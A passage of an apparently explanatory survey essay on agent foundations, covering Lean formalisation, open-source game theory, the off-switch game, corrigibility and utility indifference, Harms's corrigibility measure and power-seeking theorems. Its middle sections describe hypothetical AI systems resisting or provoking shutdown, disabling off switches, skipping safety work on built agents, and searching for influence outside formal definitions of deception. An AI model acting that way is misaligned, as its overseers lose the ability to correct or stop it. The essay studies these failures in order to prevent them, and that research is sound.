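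Iliad has tried to combine the speed of a forum with the obligations of a journal. Its first proceedings contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. Iliad later acknowledged that it had randomly assigned each author two other papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the 2025 conference, it planned to post submissions publicly and let anyone review them, while keeping the discussion between authors and reviewers confidential. It offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one.

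It also offered one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote one about a paper by Demski on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for every situation in advance and then follows it. Demski proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent will not want to rewrite itself. Herrmann warns that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs disappointing. He thinks the paper's main value is its attempt to define a fair decision problem.

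The Alignment Journal plans to continue these summaries and pay reviewers more. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $600 for a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early. The journal's editors include Kosoy, and Christiano is an adviser. It also invites refutations, counterexamples and failed attempts to formalise a result, which researchers otherwise have little reason to write up. It began inviting submissions in 2026, so it is too early to judge its reviewing.

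### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives a short introduction. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's basic rules. An author who skips a step must write "sorry" in its place, so readers can easily find the gaps. If Wentworth and Lorell had written their proof in Lean, they would have had to prove that the geometric formula was accurate enough, and they would have failed.

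If the kernel and the computer work properly, a theorem the kernel accepts follows from its definitions and assumptions as written. But *VALG* (2026), a paper on AI systems for machine learning theory, points out that the kernel can check a theorem only after someone has translated the informal idea into Lean.

A translation into Lean can go wrong, as the example of the robot and the vent shows. The robot is certain to leave the vent shut, so the textbook formula gives 0/0 as the expected utility of opening it. In Lean's standard library, dividing any number by zero gives zero, because this convention makes many proofs simpler. A programmer who carelessly copied the formula into Lean would therefore give opening the vent an expected utility of 0. If leaving it shut has an expected utility of −5, Lean will accept a proof that opening it is better. The proof is correct, but it does not show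 what would happen if the robot opened the vent.

People can also claim too much for a theorem that Lean has checked. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. Lean can confirm that preferences satisfying the axioms have a utility function, but not that an AI system satisfies the axioms or that its utility function matches what people want. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) is more careful, stating in an appendix that the Lean checks of some of its results do not verify the whole paper.

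### Agent foundations in Lean

Researchers have made the most progress with agents that reason by proof. *Foundation*, a Lean library for mathematical logic, contains Gödel's incompleteness theorems and work on provability logic. In 2026, the ModalAgents project formalised the programs of Barasz and colleagues, including FairBot, with no limit on the length of their proofs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers nine programs, some of which search only for proofs up to a fixed length. It includes Lean proofs of the outcome for each of the 45 possible pairings, 40 of which an AI system then proved again without help.

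*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) went further and settled an open problem. Critch and two colleagues had asked in 2022 what happens when Critch's version of FairBot meets a program called CupodBot. This FairBot looks only for proofs of at most k characters, and CupodBot defects only if it finds a proof within that limit that its opponent will defect.

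The answer comes from swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. The swap turns each program into the other, and it turns every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. So when FairBot and CupodBot play each other, one must cooperate and the other must defect. FairBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because it would need a proof that CupodBot cooperates too, and the proof system proves only true statements. FairBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever k is, so CupodBot does worse despite having the friendlier rule.

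Duclaux and colleagues also found that one of the examples in the 2022 paper was false. AI agents wrote most of their project's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean over about two months. A reader who trusts Lean and the Foundation library needs to check only ten basic definitions and the statements of the theorems.

The result depends on those definitions. Critch and colleagues had left the proof system partly unspecified. Duclaux and colleagues chose one whose axioms treat the two actions identically, so swapping the actions never changes a proof's length. Lean confirms the answer for that system, but readers have to judge whether it is also the answer to the original question.

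Some other pairings remain open. A program may cooperate only because its search for a proof fails. Its opponent then has to prove, within its own limit, that the search fails, and nobody knows how long such a proof must be. The same problem arose without limits for PrudentBot, which needed PA+1 to show that FairBot would defect.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI systems could formalise long proofs from mathematical research. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (April 2026) describes how the system Gauss wrote roughly 200,000 lines of Lean to check prize-winning proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Gauss started from a human-prepared plan for 8 dimensions, but worked from the original paper for 24. Two other systems, Aristotle and AxiomProver, each formalised solutions to problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had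 left open. In a smaller project, one mathematician spent ten days guiding an AI system to formalise a result in mathematical physics.

Wentworth reported more modest results in a forum discussion in 2026. Lorell tried to hand work to language models at least once a day. The models were most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", a way to find known facts relevant to a problem. They could sometimes combine a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, and they had become good at writing code for quick tests. Wentworth found them almost always useless for anything new. When someone asked about the newer models Fable and Sol, the reply was that the two researchers were still testing them, and that these models were better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

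A CORAL researcher had more success a few months later. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) answers a question from Kosoy about two ways to describe a string of n symbols. One builds the string by interleaving shorter strings, so that "abc" and "123" become "a1b2c3". The other copies evenly spaced symbols from earlier in the string. Kosoy has a practical algorithm for predicting the next symbol, which makes few mistakes on strings that can be described briefly by copying. Kosoy wanted a similar guarantee for interleaving.

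Kosoy had proved that the shortest copying description is at most about n^(1/3) times as long as the shortest interleaving one, and asked whether a better bound was possible. Mayer's paper shows that the best exponent is 1/4. For a string of 10¹² symbols, this reduces the factor from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants. The paper also shows that the comparison can't give Kosoy's algorithm the guarantee she wanted, because that would require a factor that grows no faster than some power of log n.

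AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper and wrote the Lean code. Mayer chose the research directions, decided which proofs to use, and checked the main definitions and statements in Lean. The agents also reviewed each other's work, and three of their four full audits of the paper found errors that had to be fixed.

The newer models probably explain part of the difference between the two experiences, and the kind of question may explain another part. Kosoy had already defined both kinds of description and asked about one number. When Wentworth and Lorell looked for a replacement for their faulty theorem, they didn't yet know how to measure error, so they had no fixed statement to give to a model. One success is too little evidence to show how much each factor mattered.

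### When proofs become cheap

Suppose a researcher has ten possible definitions of a goal, and proving a useful theorem about any one of them takes three months, so the researcher has to choose carefully which to study. If an AI system can prove a theorem about each in a day, the researcher will have ten correct theorems within two weeks, but will still have to work out which definition, if any, captures what people mean by a goal. Most of the effort then goes into choosing definitions and deciding which theorems are worth proving.

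Theoretical computer scientists already face a related problem. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) reports seeing more work that is done almost entirely by AI and is as good as papers at the major conferences. Feige therefore wants the field to re-examine what conferences, journals and repositories are for, and to change their policies. AI can also make reviewing faster and better. In 2026, STOC, one of the major conferences, offered authors an automated AI review of their submissions, and its organisers promised not to store the papers or train a model on them.

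Automated review may find errors in a proof, but a correct proof can still rest on a poor definition. If proofs become easier to produce, poor definitions could become harder to notice, because researchers often discover what is wrong with a definition while struggling to prove something about it. For example, Wentworth and Lorell started to list the properties that a good measure of error should have after their theorem failed.

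On the other hand, researchers can use proofs that take little effort to test definitions. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes an AI system called Theo that tests each proposed definition by proving small auxiliary results about it. A programmer who had just written the robot's expected utility in Lean could ask such a system what value the definition gives to an action the robot will certainly not take. The system would quickly prove that the value is always 0, showing the programmer that the definition needed more work.

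## Checking the definitions: does the formal object match the concept?

A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but people still have to decide whether the definition captures the concept they had in mind. Researchers can't prove that it does, because the concept is informal. They can only test it, and philosophers and logicians have been devising such tests since long before agent foundations existed.

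### Clear cases and hard cases

In conceptual analysis, a philosopher proposes conditions for a concept and other philosophers look for counterexamples. Many took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar example, someone glances at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. They have a justified true belief about the time, but few people would call it knowledge.

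The same test works on definitions of agency. Suppose a researcher defines an agent as anything whose behaviour maximises some utility function. The caretaker robot meets this definition, but so does a brick, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A brick clearly isn't an agent, so the definition is too broad. A thermostat is a harder case. It takes in information and keeps the room at 20 degrees, but people disagree about whether it has a goal.

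The philosopher Rudolf Carnap aimed instead for what he called explication, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one that agrees with it in most cases, is reasonably simple, and supports many general laws. For example, zoologists improved the concept of a fish by excluding whales. An explication of agency may count thermostats as agents or exclude them, depending on which makes the better theory, but a definition that counts bricks as agents departs too far from the original concept. Most work in agent foundations is closer to explication than to analysis.

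Both methods assume that people roughly agree about the clear cases. *We are confused about agency*, a forum post about a slogan common around MIRI, questions whether the "we" can mean everyone, since establishing that would take serious scholarship. In the discussion, one participant agreed that people have strong intuitions about agents, but said the confusion arises when they try to make those intuitions rigorous. There may also be more than one concept to capture. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper co-written by the philosopher Peter Railton, distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency.

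### Two definitions of computation that agree

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed definitions of what a person can calculate by following rules. Church used the lambda calculus, in which everything is a function and calculation means substituting one expression into another. The number 2 is the instruction "do it twice", so to add 2 and 3 you do something twice and then three more times. Turing imagined a machine that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. To add 2 and 3, it starts with two marks, a blank and three marks. It fills in the blank and erases the last mark, which leaves five.

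Turing proved that the two methods can calculate exactly the same functions. Two people who start from such different ideas of calculation are unlikely to reach the same functions by accident, but their agreement doesn't prove that either method matches the informal concept, since both could share a mistake. Kurt Gödel doubted Church's proposal and was persuaded mainly by Turing's analysis of what a person with pencil and paper can do.

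Agent foundations has smaller results of this kind, such as Eisenstat's theorem that any two perfect condensations of the same data agree. It has no comparable theorem about agency itself. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* suggests that researchers should first ask at which level of abstraction a definition of agency belongs. Computation has at least four levels:

- what a Turing machine can calculate at all
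- how much time or memory a calculation needs
- which calculations are practical in our universe
- what a particular chip or brain does

Turing's equivalence proof belongs to the first level and would hold in a universe with different physics. The post tests an alignment strategy by asking how different a universe could be before the strategy stopped working. By this test, AIXI belongs near the top because it ignores computing time. Critch's FairBot, which has a limit on proof length, belongs one level down, and ARC's work on trained networks is much closer to the bottom. The post warns against solving one problem, such as decision theory, with concepts taken haphazardly from several levels.

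The title refers to Kant's argument that no definition of God contains enough to prove that God exists. The post's author would welcome a similar argument against agent foundations or, if the attempt fails, any unexplored directions it reveals. The proposal is only a sketch, and its author has labelled the post incoherent pending a major revision.

### The off-switch game

Another test is whether the formal definition implies a consequence that the concept should have. For example, a robot that serves its owner and knows it may have misunderstood what she wants should let her switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) when expected utility theory gives this result.

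Suppose the caretaker robot has a plan to rebuild the heating. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 to the owner and 0.4 to −10. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the plan and letting the owner approve it or press the off switch.

| Robot's choice | Owner never errs | Owner errs with probability e |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 |
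| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 6 | 6 − 10e |

An owner who never errs stops the plan whenever it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to such an owner, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be good or bad. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10, or 6 − 10e. When e exceeds 0.4, the robot does better by acting without asking.

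That threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong. In general, if the plan is good with probability p, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). A robot that favours its plan therefore defers only if e is less than 1 − p. If it has studied its owner until it is 99% sure the plan is good, it will defer only to an owner who errs less than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes stop deferring. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the calculation also shows that the game defines deference as trust in the owner's judgement, whereas many people want an off switch that works even when the robot is sure they are wrong.

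*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already given an example of this gap. It describes a hypothetical AI that maximises people's inner satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it. The AI would study the question, but it would resist people who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them.

Unlike the definitions of computation, other formal versions of the game have not converged on one answer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents human error by giving the human a random utility function. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises a reformulation in which the robot never learns what the human wants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each player may know things the other doesn't, which gives the robot new reasons to disable the switch, and some simple attempts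 to encourage deference backfire.

### Neth's objections

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information that I. J. Good published in 1967. Under this theorem, an agent never expects to lose by learning something before making a decision, if learning is free. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (accepted by *Philosophical Studies*) that this comparison depends on assumptions that real AI systems may not satisfy.

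The agent must maximise expected utility, because under some other decision rules it may prefer not to learn. The robot in the earlier urn example, which judged options by their worst case, preferred letting a fair coin pick its bet to a sure payment of 0.4. But if it sees how the coin lands and then reconsiders, it faces a single bet worth 0.3 and takes the 0.4 instead. So unless it can commit in advance to the bet the coin picks, it would rather not see the result. Neth points out that designers may want AI to be cautious about unknown odds, as many people are.

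The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is too slow for large problems, and a machine that is part of the world has reason to doubt that its own updating will always work. Neth has shown elsewhere that an agent with such doubts can rationally refuse free information.

Even an agent that meets both conditions may not defer if people can send misleading signals. Suppose an assistant called Rob may book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

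This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that defers must obey the answer, while one that only learns the answer can ignore it. With a 2% error rate, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of Alice's answer.

One could reply that Rob is right not to defer to someone who is probably mistaken. Neth answers that this is true only if Rob's prior is sensible. The off-switch game was meant to protect people who can't write down the right utility function, and writing down the right prior over utility functions is presumably just as hard. This is the most damaging of Neth's points because it applies even to an ideally rational robot.

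Neth ends with the dilemma that strong assumptions allow interesting proofs but cover few possible AI systems, while weak assumptions cover more systems but allow little to be proved. Neth leaves open whether assumptions of intermediate strength would allow interesting proofs about more systems.

### A button the robot neither guards nor presses

Soares and colleagues took a different approach to corrigibility. They wanted a robot that has no incentive to resist correction, whatever it thinks of the people correcting it. For a robot with a shutdown button, they listed five desiderata:

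1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to cause the button to be pressed.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the robot its normal utility U_N if nobody presses the button and a separate utility U_S, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. But if a working day is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 4, the robot has a reason to block the button. If a shutdown is worth 15, it has a reason to scare people into pressing it.

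To remove both incentives, Soares and colleagues used a variation on Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference. It adds a correction when someone presses the button. For the robot's first action a, the correction is:

f(a) = E[U_N given no press, a] − E[U_S given a press, a]

Here the correction f is 10 − 4 = 6, so both outcomes are worth 10. The robot will no longer give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. If someone presses the button, f is the same whatever the robot does next, so it shuts down to get the higher U_S.

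This version fails the fourth desideratum. Suppose the robot is writing software for a cleaning machine, and making the machine obey the button lowers the value of a normal day from 10 to 9.9. If the robot skips this work, the machine might keep running after the button is pressed, with a value of −100 under U_S. But f then rises to 110, so the robot expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed, and it skips the work however dangerous the machine is. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but a robot that uses it acts as if it had false beliefs and may, for example, take bad gambles.

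Under the 2015 formula, the robot also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss decides whether the day is worth 10 or 0. If the robot just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value given no press is then 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The robot therefore builds the arm, which violates the third desideratum.

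Soares and colleagues thought that a better account of counterfactuals might fix the problem with the arm. They found the cleaning machine harder because it exposes a conflict between the fourth and fifth desiderata. A robot that behaves exactly like a normal one until someone presses the button can't use any resources to keep the button effective.

### When the requirements conflict

A proof that requirements conflict is useful because it shows that no definition can satisfy them all. Thornley proved three theorems of this kind about shutdown in *The shutdown problem* (2024). They suggest that agents satisfying some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

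A small example shows part of the difficulty. Suppose a robot with complete preferences is indifferent between working all day and being shut down at noon. If it then finds a slightly better plan for the afternoon, it must prefer that plan to being shut down, because it prefers the new plan to the old one. Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness, and the next section describes attempts to train agents with incomplete preferences.

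Other researchers have changed the requirements or restricted the setting. In 2019 Koen Holtman defined an agent mathematically and proved that, under stated conditions, it meets six desiderata, five of them from the 2015 paper. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single utility function with five, in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Nayebi proves that this gives exact corrigibility in one round of a partially observable off-switch game.

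Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation*, the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes how to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The method uses predictions of the reward an action would earn if the AI could prevent updates without giving anything up. An AI that judges actions this way has no reason to give anything up to prevent a real update.

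Whether these proofs capture the intended concepts depends largely on how they define words such as "truthfulness", "low impact" and "proper". In the 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues warn about a related danger. If designers add a penalty for deception to an AI that still gains from misleading them, the AI has a reason to search for ways of influencing people that the formal definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues want a system that never runs such a search.

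### A measure that passed its examples

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argued in 2024 that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, and proposed a formal measure of it. His central idea is that a corrigible AI gives people power, meaning that their values affect the world through their actions.

Harms illustrated the measure with a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, her meal is worth 70 on average. If she ordered according to values drawn at random, it would be worth about 13, so her power is about 57. If the servants bring the wrong dish 30% of the time, her power falls to about 31. If they ignore her orders and read her tastes from her face, they bring her pizza every day, but her power is zero.

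These verdicts match the intended concept, but in 2025 Harms found that an AI could get an even higher score by doing something terrible. In a smaller case that illustrates the argument, the queen's favourite dish is equally likely to be pizza or broccoli. She values her favourite at 10, the other dish at 0 and poison at −100.

The measure draws two tastes at random, one to judge the meals and one to be the queen's real taste. It takes the value of the meal she gets when she orders by the judging taste and subtracts the value of the one she gets when she orders by her real taste. Obedient servants always follow the order, while perverse servants follow it only if it conflicts with her real taste and otherwise serve poison.

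| | Score if the tastes are the same | Score if they differ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient servants | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| Perverse servants | −100 − (−100) = 0 | 10 − (−100) = 110 | 55 |

The perverse servants easily score highest on this measure. Real people usually order what they like, so an AI that maximised it would almost always serve the poison. On a larger scale, as Harms put it, the measure gives an AI an incentive to ruin the universe.

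The queen's servants were examples that Harms had thought of. Optimisation pressure is a stricter test, because it selects the highest-scoring servant from all possible ones. A robust definition has to pass this test as well as match people's judgements about familiar cases.

Removing the subtracted term would prevent the poisoning, but an AI that received an unclear order might then gather power to pursue whatever people typically want. The full measure also penalises changes to people's values, so it discourages an AI from teaching someone the history of philosophy. Harms acknowledged this fault from the start. Harms now recommends discarding the formalism, but still considers corrigibility a better target than human values as a whole.

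None of Harms's earlier readers seems to have noticed the flaw, and few had checked the mathematics. Harms found it while working on a toy problem that another researcher had suggested. Forum commenters have discussed the same danger in agent foundations generally. One pointed out that physicists and economists also use mathematics to sketch ideas before they have a settled theory. Another agreed but replied that people who encounter a mathematical model can easily fall into confirmation bias and stop asking whether it makes sense from first principles. Both are right, but someone needs to look for flaws in the sketch. Checking that the mathematics is valid isn't enough because mathematicians don't require their axioms to reflect anything real, as a post on LessWrong notes.

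### What "most reward functions" means

Many alignment researchers expect capable agents to seek power whatever their goals are, because power is useful for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove this formally. They define the power of a situation as the reward a perfectly acting agent could get from then on, averaged over a range of possible reward functions.

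Suppose the caretaker robot can let its owner switch it off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in the lobby, the kitchen or the workshop. It cares only about where it ends up. If the reward for each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off is worth 1/2 on average, and staying on is worth 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards. Staying on therefore gives the robot more power.

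There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, each giving a different reward function. Being off gets the highest reward in six of them, and the robot should stay on in the other 18.

The proof uses symmetry. In any assignment where being off is best, swapping the off state's reward with the lobby's makes the lobby best, so the robot should stay on. Swapping with the kitchen or the workshop has the same effect. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. The theorem extends this argument to environments where one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus something more.

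"Most" therefore refers to rearrangements of the same rewards among the states. It doesn't mean that a developer or a training process will probably choose one of these reward functions. The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If being off in each of five rooms counts as a separate outcome, five of the eight outcomes are shutdowns, and most rearrangements favour being off. The theorem is still correct, but whoever applies it has to justify the list of states.

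### From perfect agents to trained ones

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which get the highest possible reward. Turner and colleagues left the extension to trained systems for future work. Turner defended the focus on optimal policies as a simplified problem to solve first. A critic replied that simplicity alone doesn't make a model useful, and that some simple models mislead the people who study them.

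Turner's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the goal, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Suppose the robot picks at random among all outcomes with a reward of at least 3. It isn't optimal, since it often accepts a 3 when it could get a 4. But averaged over the 24 assignments, it still stays on three-quarters of the time.

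This answers the objection that real systems aren't perfect. But developers choose data and rewards to get particular behaviour, rather than by shuffling rewards, and they can select against systems that resist shutdown. The theorem shows that many other settings would produce power-seeking, but not how likely developers are to use one of them. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines several such theorems and doubts that they support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

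Turner has since become one of the critics. In a warning added to an early post about the theorems, Turner calls the post's picture of reward functions badly unrealistic and expects it to harm the intuitions of readers who don't already know why it is unrealistic. In training, reward mostly determines how the network's weights change, and the resulting system need not have reward as its goal, so counting reward functions does not count the goals that trained systems will have.

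## Testing the theory on present AI systems

Turner changed course after thinking about how training works, which researchers can study by experiment. Yet some agent foundations researchers plan no experiments. Alex Altair explained why in a LessWrong essay in August 2025, and readers disputed nearly every step of his argument. Other researchers have tested several of the field's assumptions on neural networks.

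### Altair's argument

Altair starts from the claim that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. The caretaker robot's program would keep the rooms warm whether it ran on silicon chips or brass gears, so a theorist can study the program without examining the hardware.

The agents that worry Altair are much more powerful than any that exist, so nobody can experiment on them. Altair thinks that building one for an experiment would be too dangerous to justify, and that present models do not yet show the phenomenon that needs explaining. A commenter on *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* goes further and calls empirical work on superintelligence strictly impossible before superintelligence exists.

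Altair concludes that the field lacks understanding, not data. Everyday observations fit many theories of matter, so chemists needed experiments to choose between them. With AI, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms start out. They want to know what follows from those laws, such as what fraction of AI systems will seek power as a means to other ends. Altair thinks existing knowledge determines the answer, just as a set of axioms determines whether a conjecture is true.

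The model for this kind of work is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Altair doubts that it depended on any experiment. Researchers also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Some experience is necessary, since Archimedes had probably never met anything that would suggest the idea of a computing machine. But Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have developed the theory of computation without knowing about transistors.

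Altair also wrote that Turing wanted to build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics set by David Hilbert. Altair admitted not being very confident about the history. Turing needed no experiments either way, but the correction weakens the comparison, because agent foundations has few questions as definite as Hilbert's. Hilbert had asked for a procedure that decides whether any given statement of logic is provable, so Turing could tell when he had an answer.

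### Objections and replies

The longest reply came from an anonymous critic in the LessWrong comments, who suspected that computation is unusually easy to define exactly. Attempts to do the same for many other intuitive concepts have failed, and nobody knows yet whether agency can be defined exactly.

The critic also pointed out that researchers can test theories of agency on humans, who pursue goals some of the time, and on language models, which anyone can question cheaply. If a theory explains nothing about either, the critic sees no reason to trust its predictions about the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy. Researchers also need data to find out how much humans and models behave like agents.

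The critic's third complaint was that people remember the elegant mathematical theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger number that describe nothing. A defender replied that people forget most failed experiments too, and that a few successes can be worth many failures. The defender's examples included Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be an irregular crystal. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded only because scientists then checked them against observations.

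Altair replied that "experiments" had referred only to work like running code on neural networks, not to every kind of contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions are realistic, and plans to apply a theory as soon as one makes strong claims. After more than three years of work, no theory had reached that point, and Altair would not be surprised to need a few more years. This position is more reasonable than the one the critic attacked, but it gives outsiders nothing to check in the meantime.

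Another reader, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because its distinctive effects appear at energies far beyond the reach of any experiment. Altair said the aim was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked for examples of such predictions, and Cole Wyeth offered one. Wyeth had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from the mixture of all programs that AIXI uses as its prior. They apparently are, though Wyeth called the evidence very loose.

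Mateusz Bagiński was partly persuaded by the comparison with Turing but thought agency might be more like a complex system. Biologists, for instance, first measured how an animal's metabolism grows with its size, and theorists later derived the pattern from how blood vessels branch. In a case like that, theorists wouldn't have known what to explain without the measurements.

### Is there a middle position?

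In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of forum posts from 2026, Fernand0 rejects as meaningless the compromise that agent foundations is worthwhile but needs more empirical grounding. One of the posts, *Bunk in AF*, uses two characters, Alice and Bob, to describe the only two positions that Fernand0 thinks make sense. Alice believes in a self-contained mathematical theory of agency, like the theory of computation. Experiments might help people apply it, but they would not be part of it, just as building a computer proves no theorem about computability. Bob thinks no such theory exists, so experimenters should salvage the useful pieces and drop the idea of a separate field. Both agree that the field contains bad work and that some of it would benefit from data, but for opposite reasons.

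This is a fair point about what a finished theory would look like. It is less helpful to a researcher who doesn't know whether Alice or Bob is right, because experiments are one way to find out. An experiment can show that present systems don't satisfy a theorem's assumptions, or that a conjecture that goes beyond the theorem is false, though it can't refute a correct theorem.

### Belief states in an artificial language

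One such conjecture comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems. Computational mechanics shows that predicting a process can be harder than generating it, because even a predictor who knows exactly how the process works has to infer its current state.

Suppose a warning lamp in the caretaker robot's building repeats a three-minute pattern in which it is off for a minute, on for a minute, then either on or off for a minute with equal probability. The robot knows the pattern but not which minute comes next, so it gives each a probability of 1/3. It then sees the lamp on. This rules out the "off" minute, and the "on" minute was twice as likely as the random one to produce this observation. So the random minute comes next with probability 2/3, and the "off" minute with probability 1/3. If the lamp is on again in the next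 minute, that minute must be the random one, and the robot knows its place in the pattern.

In general, let η be the row of probabilities for the hidden states, and let T(x) be the table of probabilities that the process moves from one state to another while producing the symbol x. After seeing x, the correct belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The correct beliefs after every possible sequence of symbols form a pattern of points that researchers can calculate in advance.

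Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that this pattern would appear inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They trained a small one to predict the next symbol of a process with three hidden states. The correct beliefs about which state this process is in form a fractal. They then used linear regression to look for a flat projection of the 64 numbers in the network's final layer that matched these beliefs. They found the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief was paired with which input, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals by itself.

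The network might have stored only its predictions for the next symbol, which are less informative than a belief. At the start, for example, the robot thinks the lamp is equally likely to be on or off in the next minute. It thinks the same after seeing "on, off", but this time seeing the lamp in the next minute will be enough to work out its exact place in the pattern. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a process with 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers of this network, and no single layer contained them all.

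The theory implies that a perfect predictor needs the information in these beliefs, but it doesn't specify how the predictor must store it. A hand-built transformer solves the second process perfectly without arranging the beliefs in this simple layout. A failed search would therefore have been evidence against the layout, but not against the need for beliefs. The positive result shows that ordinary training finds the simple layout, which the mathematics could not establish. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

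### From artificial languages to English

These processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols, but an exact belief about everything behind an English text would be far too large for any network. To study how a network might save space, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into one stream of symbols. A belief about all five together needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10. The networks used about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly. When the researchers linked the processes so that separate beliefs lost some information, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions slowly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*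 (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, also changes how beliefs are updated.

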